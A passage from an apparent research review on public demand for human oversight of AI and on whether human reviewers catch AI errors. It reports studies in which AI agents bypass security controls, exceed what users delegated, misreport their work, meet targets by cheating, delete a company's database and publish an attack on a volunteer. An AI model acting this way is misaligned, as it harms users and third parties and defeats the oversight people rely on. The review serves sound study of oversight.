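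Each type of error appeared in only one story, so the results may reflect the setting (career advice, research or restaurant bookings) as much as the type of error (bias, invention or factual error). Ashktorab and colleagues also measured reactions only to errors that the user, Alice, noticed and the chatbot then corrected. A biased suggestion that nobody questions, or an invented source that reaches a published article, might seem considerably worse.

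### The failures people expect, and who should act

Before asking for a safeguard, people need some idea of what could go wrong. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 960 people in the US to one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, with two scenarios for each of 12 kinds of failure. Half the participants read only how someone was using Waso and suggested what might go wrong. The others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was.

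Participants who had to suggest a failure mostly thought of bad output. About 28% of answers mentioned poor quality and 27% mentioned hallucination (false information that the AI makes up). Few mentioned failures that happen before anyone uses the system, such as improper data collection by its developer. A person reading the output could catch some of the failures participants thought of, but would miss most of the ones they overlooked. Public support for human review may therefore depend partly on which failures are visible.

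The consequences people imagined depended more on what the AI was used for than on its failure. In two scenarios, Waso failed at common-sense reasoning. Participants worried about spreading false beliefs when it told the organiser of a trivia night that no African country begins with K, and about injury when it put nuts in a recipe for a guest with an allergy. Within each scenario, participants often named similar consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. This supports the view that differences between domains partly reflect expected harm, though only about 20 participants read each version of a scenario.

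Li and colleagues also asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI in general. About 49% of participants named governments and regulators, 47% AI companies and 12% users, and many named several parties. This question concerned responsibility for preventing harm, which differs from blame for a particular failure. Participants did not assign blame within their scenarios, but the researchers cite Lima and colleagues, who found that people overwhelmingly blamed a system's developers or users after it had caused harm.

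People seem reluctant to hold the machine itself responsible. In the loan, X-ray and chemical-plant experiments, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether their adviser took responsibility for its actions. The human colleague scored between 4.4 and 5.1, and the AI between 2.7 and 3.7. In the chatbot study, participants' agreement that chatbots control and are accountable for their actions averaged 2.5 out of 7. Many said that a chatbot is just code, or that the people behind it are responsible. Some disliked the chatbot's explanation that its biased advice came from its training data, because it sounded like an excuse.

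These answers give two different reasons for oversight. The wish for companies and regulators to prevent harm supports testing and rules before release, while the wish for someone to answer for a decision supports putting a human in charge of each case. The second reason could matter more in fields where people expect a professional to take responsibility, but this is a guess, because none of these researchers compared blame for the same failure in different fields.

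### How users judge the failures of AI agents

An AI agent can fail in ways that a system with a single output can't, such as by exceeding its instructions or misreporting what it has done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 categories of such failures from 163,487 Reddit posts. They then invited 120 experienced agent users to judge these failures, and 73 took part in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five categories and rated them from 1 to 5, which produced 365 sets of ratings, or 14 to 17 per category.

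Users rated bypassing a security control (4.2) and exposing private information (4.1) as the most serious failures. Bypassing security also reduced their willingness to delegate again more than other failures did. The least serious failures included an agent wrongly describing its own tools, for example by denying that it could send email (1.8), and asking for permission unnecessarily (1.9). Users found some failures both serious and hard to notice, including taking consequential actions without asking.

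This resembles the difference between misses and false alarms on the railway. An unnecessary request for approval takes a moment of the user's time, while failing to ask can have much worse consequences. Users might still tire of unnecessary requests if they received dozens a day, and a rating of one scenario can't capture that.

Across the 23 categories, the failures that participants considered most serious also tended to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). People may therefore want human review most for the failures that a reviewer is least likely to see. The correlation does not establish that being hidden makes a failure seem worse. For example, an agent that gets around a security control may be both dangerous and hard to observe because it acts where the user isn't looking.

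Participants who had experienced a failure themselves rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, and were 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users have found practical remedies. But all participants were still frequent users, so the sample left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed, which may be the milder ones.

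Users tended to suggest restricting an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking its output by hand when it had misreported its work or met a target by cheating. Across all failures, the most common remedy was to rewrite the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term changes. Users thus preferred human review mainly where they could no longer rely on the agent's own account.

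People also don't reliably recall the AI failures they have experienced. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. Someone answering a general survey question about oversight probably has only a few failures in mind, and these may not be the most common ones. Nearly half the participants were software engineers, so their priorities may not match those of people who use agents for travel or health.

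### Where failures occur in an agent's work

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which they grouped into three phases of the interaction between a person and an agent. These phases differ from the four decision stages. They also separated low-autonomy incidents, in which the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, from high-autonomy incidents, in which the agent worked alone between check-ins.

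| Phase | Typical problem | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | The user can't see, steer or limit the system | A home assistant sent a private conversation to an acquaintance without the couple noticing | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices, stops or repairs the failure in time | A consultancy's report contained invented research that readers found only after publication | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
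| Over time | The system's behaviour or permissions drift, or the user comes to depend on it | A chatbot used first names that users had never given it | An agent running a vending business gave goods away until the business failed |

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, but more autonomy often left users less able to respond. The reader of a report can question an invented source before relying on it, while the owner of the database had nine seconds to respond. A person monitoring the agent offers little protection against a failure this fast, however serious people think it is, but requiring approval before the deletion could have prevented it.

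The purchase of eggs shows a further problem for rules based on decision stage. The user had asked the agent to acquire information, but it also chose an option and carried it out. Going beyond what the user had delegated was the most common kind of failure in the collection, with 261 incidents, though not all of these involved a change of stage. A request to look up prices would not trigger a rule that requires approval only for tasks that involve payment, so the approval would have to apply to the payment itself.

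The incidents show what can go wrong but not how people judge it. Their counts do not measure how common each failure is, because public reports favour dramatic cases. Some incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, as when one agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The ratings of agent failures come only from users, who chose to delegate the work. People affected by someone else's agent might judge the same failure more harshly and want a different kind of review.

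### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies reported here varies domain, decision stage and AI failure together. The experiments on loans, X-rays and the chemical plant varied the task and whether the adviser made an error, but the adviser only made recommendations. Müller varied the error and its danger, but only in one field and at one stage. The scenarios about chatbots and agents cover many uses and failures, but the researchers did not present the same failure at different decision stages in several fields. None of them measured oversight demand on the four-step scale either, although the agent users' preference for checking some outputs by hand is close to such a measure.

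An experiment could cross two fields, such as medicine and hiring, with two decision stages and two kinds of error. The AI would either recommend a choice or carry it out, and it would either miss someone who should have been selected for treatment or an interview, or select someone who should not have been. Participants would separately rate how serious the error is, how noticeable it is and how much blame it warrants, and then say how much human involvement the decision should have. The researchers would also need to vary the size of the harm independently of the field.

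Such an experiment would have to be large. If N people are split evenly into eight groups and each gives one answer, the standard error of the three-way interaction is 8σ/√N, where σ is again the standard deviation of answers within a group. This is twice the standard error of a two-way interaction, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. Each combination would also need several scenarios.

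## Experiments that vary domain and the role of AI together

Several experiments come close to the missing one because they vary both the field and the AI's role. They define that role differently, and few of the researchers tested whether its effect depends on the field. Where they did not, their published averages sometimes allow a rough test.

### Leg scans and academic advice

In an experiment published in September 2026, Kim and colleagues asked 166 people to imagine being a patient during an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Participants watched a video of a technician taking images for a specialist to interpret later. In one version, the technician had no AI and compared the images with a reference book at two points. In another, an AI monitored the whole scan and automatically gave spoken feedback at those points. In the third, the AI gave feedback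 only when the technician asked for it. Half the participants saw the technician make an error at each point and correct it with help from the book or the AI. The others saw no errors. Every scan ended successfully, and the AI was always right.

The team combined these answers with data from 157 people in its own earlier experiment on academic advising, which had the same three versions and also varied whether the human expert made errors. Everyone rated the expert on eight outcomes. Perceived expertise, on a seven-point scale, gave the clearest result:

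| Field | No AI | Automatic check | Check on request | Automatic check minus no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 5.87 | 5.73 | 5.67 | −0.14 |
| Medicine | 4.61 | 5.71 | 4.99 | +1.11 |
| Medicine minus advising | −1.26 | −0.02 | −0.68 | +1.25 |

Automatic checking raised the technician's perceived expertise by 1.11 points but left the advisor's almost unchanged. The difference between these two effects, the interaction, is about 1.25 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.9. Small discrepancies are due to rounding. A joint test of all combinations of field and AI role was significant (F(2, 311) = 6.39, p = 0.002) and remained so after Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections for eight outcomes (adjusted p = 0.015 for each). The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

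The bottom row of the table suggests another explanation for the same result. Without AI, people rated the technician 1.26 points below the advisor, but with automatic checking they rated the two almost equally. The interaction may therefore come from the technician's low rating without AI. In that version, the technician twice stops to look something up in a book, which could easily seem inexperienced. If that is the reason, the interaction has more to do with the book than with medicine, and it might not appear if the technician worked alone without consulting a book.

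The scale also limited how much the advisor's rating could rise. An equal rise of 1.11 points would have taken its average to 6.98 out of 7, which is practically impossible. But this ceiling doesn't explain why the rating didn't rise at all.

Of the few participants who commented, some took a request for AI help as a sign of uncertainty or inexperience, while others thought it showed care. Some described automatic checking as a safeguard. These comments could explain why the automatic version did best in medicine, but Kim's team treats them as anecdotes.

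### The outcomes that showed no interaction

None of the other seven outcomes showed a significant interaction between field and AI role. The p-values ranged from 0.062, for willingness to use the same expert again, to 0.567, for the expert's perceived goodwill. The result for expertise depends on including the version without AI. In a comparison of only automatic checks and checks on request, the interaction had a p-value of 0.041 before the Holm correction and 0.29 after it. The data therefore support a difference between fields in the effect of adding an automatic check, but provide little evidence about whether who starts the check matters more in medicine.

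These null results are weak evidence that AI's role has the same effect in both fields. Each combination of field, role and error had only 22 to 29 participants. For expertise, the standard error of the interaction was about 0.35 points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if its true size was at least about one point, which is large on a seven-point scale. The small samples also mean that the 1.25-point estimate is probably too high.

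The experts' errors lowered all eight ratings, even though every error was corrected before the end of the scan. Averaged over both fields, perceived expertise fell from 5.81 to 5.05, and general trust in the expert fell from 79 to 68 on a scale from 1 to 100. None of the eight drops differed significantly between advising and medicine. The averages imply that an error lowered general trust by about 15 points for the advisor and about 7 for the technician, the opposite of what we would expect if higher stakes made people less forgiving. The confidence interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the drops could be equal or the advisor's could be far larger.

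The effect of AI's role may have depended on both the field and whether an error occurred. After a faultless scan, willingness to use the technician again averaged 6.2 out of 7 with automatic checking, 4.7 with checks on request and 4.6 without AI. This pattern did not appear after errors or in advising. The evidence for the three-way interaction depended on the statistical model, with a p-value of 0.054 in the analysis of variance but 0.005 in a cumulative link model. The researchers relied mainly on the analysis of variance, so they treat the result as exploratory.

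### A check by AI is not a check on AI

In this experiment, the AI reviews a person's work, which reverses the usual arrangement of oversight. Participants said how much they trusted the expert, the AI and the two together, but not how much human review an AI should have. The AI also never makes a mistake, so they had little reason to want human review. The result is useful evidence that how AI enters a professional's work can matter more in one field than in another, but we can't infer from it that demand for oversight differs between fields.

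It also does not concern decision stage in the sense of the four functions. The two AI versions differed only in how the check began. In both, the AI analysed the images and suggested corrections, and the technician carried them out.

The comparison of fields is also less secure than the comparison of AI roles. People were randomly assigned to a version of the scan or the advising session, but not to a field. The advising experiment was interactive, and the medical one was a short video. If people simply give lower ratings after a video, all the medical averages fall equally and the interaction between field and AI role is unaffected. But the interaction would be affected if, for example, an AI voice is more noticeable in a video than AI help is in an interactive session. Each field also has only one scenario. Taking ultrasound images of a leg vein is a structured task with visible standards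 for a good image, and people might react quite differently to automatic checks on a surgeon or a psychiatrist.

### Five domains and two levels of human involvement

In *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*, Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) covered more domains and varied who makes the decision. They recruited 103 French-speaking participants through social networks and universities in Quebec. Each read 20 short scenarios about a conversational AI, one for every combination of five domains and four types of support (decision support, communication, creativity, and research and analysis). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to versions with either high or low human involvement.

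In one scenario, someone opening a pastry shop asks an AI for a logo. With high involvement, the AI offers several logos, and the owner picks one and then consults a friend who is a graphic designer. With low involvement, the AI produces a single logo and the owner uses it immediately. The two conditions therefore differ both in decision selection and in whether the owner gets a second opinion.

Average trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was as follows.

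| Domain | Low human involvement | High human involvement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.60 | 2.87 | +0.27 |
| Business | 3.13 | 3.67 | +0.54 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 3.40 | 3.36 | −0.04 |
| Arts and entertainment | 3.46 | 3.71 | +0.25 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 3.59 | 3.30 | −0.29 |

The interaction between domain and human involvement was significant for trust (F(4, 196) = 4.27, p = 0.005). With more human involvement, trust was higher in business and lower in technology. Domain had a much larger effect, accounting for 37% of the variation in trust that other factors didn't explain, compared with 8% for the interaction. This was mainly because people trusted AI least in health, regardless of who made the decision.

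There are good reasons not to rely on this interaction. The test's degrees of freedom imply that it used complete answers from only about 51 people, half of the participants. Of the five outcomes tested, this was also the only one with a significant interaction between domain and involvement. The result would remain significant after a correction for those five tests, but the p-value would only just reach the 5% threshold if the correction also covered the five similar tests for type of support.

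The outcome closest to oversight demand was how appropriate people thought it was for the AI to make a decision. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.175), but domain again had a large effect. On a seven-point scale, health scored 2.8 with low human involvement and 3.3 with high involvement, while every other domain scored between 4.0 and 4.8. People seem to have based their ratings more on whether AI belonged in the domain at all than on how humans and AI divided the work.

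The four types of support could have provided a second test, because research and analysis resembles the information analysis stage and decision support is close to decision selection. Zinopoulos and colleagues found that people trusted AI more for creative work than for the other three types, but they averaged over domains before comparing the types. They did not test whether the effect of support type depends on domain, although every participant saw all 20 combinations of domain and support type. Such a test would still have had only one scenario per combination.

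### Tax, welfare and bail

The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues had far more participants. The researchers expected no particular differences between the three government tasks and assumed in their main models that AI had the same effect in each, so they did not test whether the effect varied by task. They published separate results for each task, which give some idea of how much it varied.

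Compared with work done by officials, AI described only by its benefits raised trust in government by 0.41 points for tax, 0.67 for welfare and 0.38 for bail on a seven-point scale. The largest difference between these effects, 0.29 points, is about 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The same descriptions strengthened the feeling that people were losing control over government decisions, by 0.35 points for tax, 0.23 for welfare and 0.43 for bail. Each effect had the same direction in all three fields and varied modestly in size.

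Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the current amount. This is the nearest thing to a demand in the experiment, and here the fields do differ. The published models imply roughly these shares wanting less AI:

| Task | Officials do the work | AI on which the state has become dependent | AI whose decisions are hard to contest | AI that nobody can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
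| Tax | 15% | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Welfare | 12% | 74% | 64% | 74% |
| Bail | 25% | 68% | 64% | 68% |

Reading about dependency raised the share wanting less AI by about 60 percentage points for welfare and 43 for bail. The effect is also larger for welfare in log-odds, and by a rough calculation the gap is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the difference comes almost entirely from the first column. Before reading about any risk, people were more wary of AI in bail decisions than in welfare. After reading about a specific risk, about two-thirds or more wanted less AI in every field. Differences between domains in other surveys may likewise partly reflect the risks people assume when the survey describes none.

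The three vignettes also don't hold the decision stage constant across domains. The tax AI checks whether a return is complete and plausible, and the bail AI produces a risk score for a judge, who formally keeps the decision. Both tasks are information analysis. The welfare AI applies the eligibility rules, and straightforward applications are often approved within a day, which sounds like decision selection. The existing services also had different faults. Welfare applicants waited four to six weeks for an answer, whereas bail judges were criticised for being inconsistent. The promise of ending a long wait may be why AI increased trust most in welfare.

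In one version of the tax and welfare vignettes, officials still formally had to approve every decision, but staff cuts had left them with so many cases that they approved most without checking. Pooled across all three tasks, the version with this contestability problem lowered trust by 0.45 points relative to officials doing the work, while AI with only benefits raised it by 0.51. The nominal reviewer did not reassure people, but the vignettes also described slow and difficult appeals, so the reviewer's failings account for only part of the fall.

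### Three degrees of automation in four fields

In *Humans versus machines* (2022), Kern, Gerdon and colleagues use the design that best matches the question of decision stage. They surveyed a random sample of the German population in July 2021 and received usable answers from about 3,900 people. Each respondent judged four cases, one each from banking, employment, criminal justice and public job agencies.

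The researchers compared three versions of the same decision, each giving a computer program a larger role. Suppose a job agency is choosing who gets extra support. In the mainly human version, the program supplies information, and an employee compares the job seeker with people who benefited from the support and then decides. In the middle version, the program makes the comparison and recommends an answer, but the employee still decides. In the automated version, the program decides.

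The researchers also varied a decision's effect on people separately from its field. The employment cases covered both hiring and dismissal during a probation period, and the job agency could either offer support or cut someone's benefits. Only criminal justice lacked a punitive version, because they thought it too problematic to show respondents. This design is a considerable improvement on other surveys, which usually use a whole field to represent either helpful or harmful decisions.

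Across the scenarios, people thought a human decision based on an automated recommendation was about as fair as a mainly human one, and fairer than a decision by the algorithm alone. American job seekers likewise cared much more about whether a human decided than about how much the AI contributed beforehand. Kern and colleagues also concluded that the preference for human oversight varied by context, which is direct evidence that context and the AI's role interact. Participants rated fairness and acceptability on four-point scales, so the evidence is about how people react to a given level of oversight rather than which level they would choose.

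Grankvist, Larsson and Lindström Kupiainen (2026) also compared supportive and autonomous AI, in healthcare, finance, education and the workplace. Kim and colleagues report that the study found broad preferences that recurred across the four fields, along with meaningful differences between them. Supportive and autonomous are wider categories than the three steps in the German experiment, so this comparison mainly concerns whether AI helps a person or acts alone.

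Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, compared only the two extremes, human and algorithmic decision-makers. About 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers in either bail or bank lending, each described by its record of mistakes. On average, they preferred humans even when the algorithm performed equally well. The researchers used two fields to check that their findings were not peculiar to one, and people ranked different kinds of mistakes in the same order in both. Respondents differed considerably in whether they preferred a human, so a difference between two fields may be small compared with the differences among people judging the same field.

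### Human responsibility against precision

Another way to compare domains is to measure what people would give up to have a human in charge. In *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare*, Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm (2026) ran the same conjoint experiment with three samples of about 300 Danes each. One sample considered a home loan, another guilt in an assault case, and the third a skin cancer diagnosis. The researchers used focus groups to choose decisions of roughly equal importance, so differences between domains are less likely to reflect differences in stakes. Respondents repeatedly chose which of three AI systems they would trust most.

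A professional's responsibility for the final decision mattered most in finance and law, whereas precision mattered most in healthcare. This difference in ranking does not by itself show that people care less about human authority in medicine, which would contradict most of the surveys. Importance in such an experiment is usually an attribute's share of the total weight of all the attributes, so it can fall when another attribute matters more. Suppose human responsibility is worth 30 points to people in both lending and medicine, precision is worth 20 points in lending and 50 in medicine, and nothing else matters. Responsibility then has 60% of the weight in lending and 37.5% in medicine, even though people value it equally in both.

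The ranking also depends on which options the researchers include. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Danish experiment on healthcare alone, found that the physician's responsibility carried 46.8% of the weight and the AI's performance only 6.6%. None of the AI systems performed worse than physicians, and the researchers thought that including one that did would probably have raised the weight of performance. The order of human responsibility and accuracy thus differed between experiments within one field, so a similar difference between fields need not be due to the fields themselves.

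*Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm and Ploug, 2023) avoided the problem of shares by having people rate each safeguard separately. In December 2021, 643 Danes rated how far they agreed that it was important for a human to be responsible for a decision, from 1 (complete agreement) to 5 (complete disagreement). The averages ranged from 1.36 for medical diagnosis to 1.90 for a parking ticket, with a police investigation at 1.51 and a consumer loan at 1.76.

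Holm and Ploug emphasise that such differences are small and that people wanted every safeguard in every context. But of the five safeguards, human responsibility varied most between contexts. Its averages spanned 0.54 points, compared with 0.16 for knowing that the AI does not discriminate and 0.23 for performing at least as well as a human. Most answers were close to the end of the scale, which limited how much the averages could differ. The questionnaire did not vary what the AI did, so the results show a main effect of domain but cannot show whether domain interacts with stage.

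### A general preference or a dependence on setting

Three of the experiments provide enough detail to compare the effect of AI's role in different fields.

| Experiment | Change | Outcome | Smallest effect | Largest effect | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinopoulos and colleagues | More human involvement | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | −0.29 (technology) | +0.54 (business) | About 51 |
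| Kim and colleagues | Automatic AI check added | Perceived expertise (1 to 7) | −0.14 (advising) | +1.11 (medicine) | 323 |
| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with benefits replaces officials | Trust in government (1 to 7) | +0.38 (bail) | +0.67 (welfare) | 1,198 |

The effect changes direction between fields only in the two smaller experiments, and the negative effect isn't large in either. This pattern would be expected if chance exaggerated the differences in small samples. It doesn't prove that, because the experiments also measured different things, and trust in a government is probably harder to change than an opinion of a technician in a video.

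Older research seems to support a stronger dependence on setting. Starke and colleagues (2021) reviewed fourteen studies that compared human and algorithmic decisions in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and found ambiguous results. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to make fairer decisions and 33% expected humans to. In another study, participants considered algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice, but later surveys found people most reluctant to let AI decide in those same fields.

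Part of this disagreement comes from the options people are given. If they must choose between a biased official and an impersonal machine, they may well choose the machine in some fields. The German experiment also included a person who decides with help from AI, and people viewed that option as favorably as a mainly human decision and more favorably than full automation.

The evidence therefore suggests that people generally prefer humans to have authority over the final decision, though the strength of this preference varies by field. The variation is probably modest, although Kern's finding that it exists is stronger evidence than any of the small interactions. The field seems to matter more for other questions, such as whether an automatic check makes a professional look more competent or how much accuracy people would give up for human responsibility. Willingness to have AI involved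 at all also differs greatly between fields, but this is a main effect of domain rather than an interaction with AI's role.

This judgement covers only part of the decision, because most of these experiments compare AI that helps someone decide with AI that decides, and none separates making a decision from carrying it out. An AI that selects which benefit claims to refuse could send the refusals immediately or hold them until an official releases them. People might think that delay is pointless for a parking ticket but essential for a welfare payment. If so, demand for oversight would vary more across domains at this last stage than at the earlier ones.

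## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

People who ask for human review usually expect the reviewer to notice the AI's mistakes. Reviewers can miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues explain in *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on recruitment, that some users never look at the information behind a recommendation, while others look at it and still follow the wrong advice. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overturn a correct output, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a bleed.

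### The correction rate and the spoiling rate

Measuring both faults takes two numbers:

correction rate = AI errors the reviewer corrects / all AI errors

spoiling rate = correct outputs the reviewer overturns / all correct outputs

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the second rate overcorrection. In place of the first rate, it reports the complement, undercorrection, which is the share of errors the reviewer lets through.

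The share of AI errors a reviewer corrects has to be read alongside the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. When outputs are yes-or-no, a reviewer who rejects everything corrects every error but also spoils every correct output, and one who rejects a fifth of outputs at random scores 20% on both. The gap between the two rates therefore shows whether the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

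Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Reviewers' final decisions therefore can't be reliably inferred from a study that only asks what they think of an output.

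### Debt cases in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, spending about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have fixed first.

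In one study, an AI assistant checked each file against seven legal requirements, marked each requirement as satisfied or not, and highlighted the passages that supported its answer. Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

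Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. This happened only a few times per requirement, but it happened across the requirements, which suggests a mild automation bias. The students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

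The published accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how often students spoiled correct outputs. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time and students using it about 94%. That one-point gain is the share of all outputs that students corrected minus the share they spoiled. If they corrected between half and all of the assistant's errors, they spoiled between about 3% and 7% of its correct outputs.

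Students improved most on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. The highlighted passages probably explain much of this, because checking a quotation is quicker than finding it. On one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than in the original complaint, students with the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone. They still found 17 of the 18 defects, while unassisted students found 11.

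The students' working conditions may have mattered as much as the AI. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and even those without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one part of the audit, although six had such defects. But the students were new to the work and used the assistant in only one session. Staff who used it for months might come to rely on it too much, or learn where it tends to err.

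### Discrimination in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review when the reviewer has no file to check the AI against (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

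About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when an AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. But the advice did influence them. They slightly favoured women without AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on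 discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The evidence is stronger for nationality than for gender. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), found that the generic AI's nationality grades clearly shifted choices towards Germans, while its gender grades had only a marginal influence. The reversal from favouring women to favouring men appeared mainly among male participants.

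Participants ignored most of the advice, so automation bias does not explain these results. But they did not single out the discriminatory recommendations to override. They also had a financial reason not to, since the generic AI's choices would have earned them more than the fair AI's. The 13 professionals interviewed put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Researchers who use a correction rate assume that reviewers share their definition of an error, but here a discriminatory recommendation could also be the most profitable one.

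The report also allows a comparison of the two domains.

| Average result | Hiring (sums completed) | Lending (points repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the generic AI recommended | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Applicants the fair AI recommended | 61.2 | 114.9 |

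In both hiring and lending, professionals did no better than chance without AI, and using AI did not improve their results. Always following the generic AI would have improved results by about 8% in hiring and 9% in lending. Always following the fair AI would have helped lenders more (7%) than employers (2%). These estimates may be too high, because the researchers did not test the AI on a separate group of applicants.

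The domains differed more in what professionals thought of the AI. HR professionals said they relied on it more than bankers did (about 2.85 against 2.55 on a four-point scale) and rated it as fairer and more accurate. But people who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations. Before any AI was involved, bankers gave weight to income and did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, while HR professionals gave no weight to income. Reviewers of the same AI could therefore introduce different biases in different fields.

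### What makes reviewers check

Several experiments have tried to make reviewers more careful. In one by Kupfer and colleagues, participants selected job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some read a warning that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. The warning led people to check more of the underlying data, but the reminder of responsibility did not. This casts doubt on the idea that putting a named person in charge makes that person review more carefully.

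People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, and careful people may simply do both. Kupfer's team also varied how much the dashboard condensed the data, and people who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the part that displayed it. The team recommends condensing the data less for reviewers, though spending less time on one part of the dashboard is only indirect evidence that someone would miss an error.

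Beck and colleagues measured both rates directly in a larger experiment. They asked 2,784 people in the US to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves to control which errors appeared. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

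The extra step of supplying an answer made participants correct fewer errors, as we would expect if people avoid effort. But they also changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones, and overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% with the extra step, 66% without), though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at judging. That reluctance could still be harmful if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as with a missed tumour.

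The kind of error affected detection far more than the extra step did. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. In one table where the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, just 21% accepted it, a spoiling rate of 79%. These differences arose among the same reviewers doing one task.

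About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones corrected more errors and changed more correct figures to wrong ones, but were more accurate overall. People who want more human review might therefore make better reviewers, although Beck's team measured general attitudes to AI, not oversight demand. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, nor did showing participants three wrong answers at the start.

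### What people prefer and what they follow

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) tested whether people rely more on an AI built in the way they prefer. In two sets of problems, 216 people in the UK judged whether a patient had heart disease and whether a football team had won its home match. They first made their own decision. If the AI disagreed, they saw its advice and could change their answer.

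Half the participants could choose whether experts, an algorithm or both had selected the information the AI used. They chose both 48% of the time, experts alone 32% and an algorithm alone 20%. The researchers randomly assigned the other half to one of these methods. The AI gave the same advice under every method.

People said they wanted human expertise in the AI, but whether it was expert-based or algorithm-based had no significant effect on how often they followed its advice. Letting them choose the method had no significant effect either. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the data are consistent with the odds of following an expert-based AI being anywhere from about 14% lower to almost 90% higher than for an algorithm-based one. The experts also contributed while the AI was being built, so this is only indirect evidence about the demand for someone to review its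 outputs.

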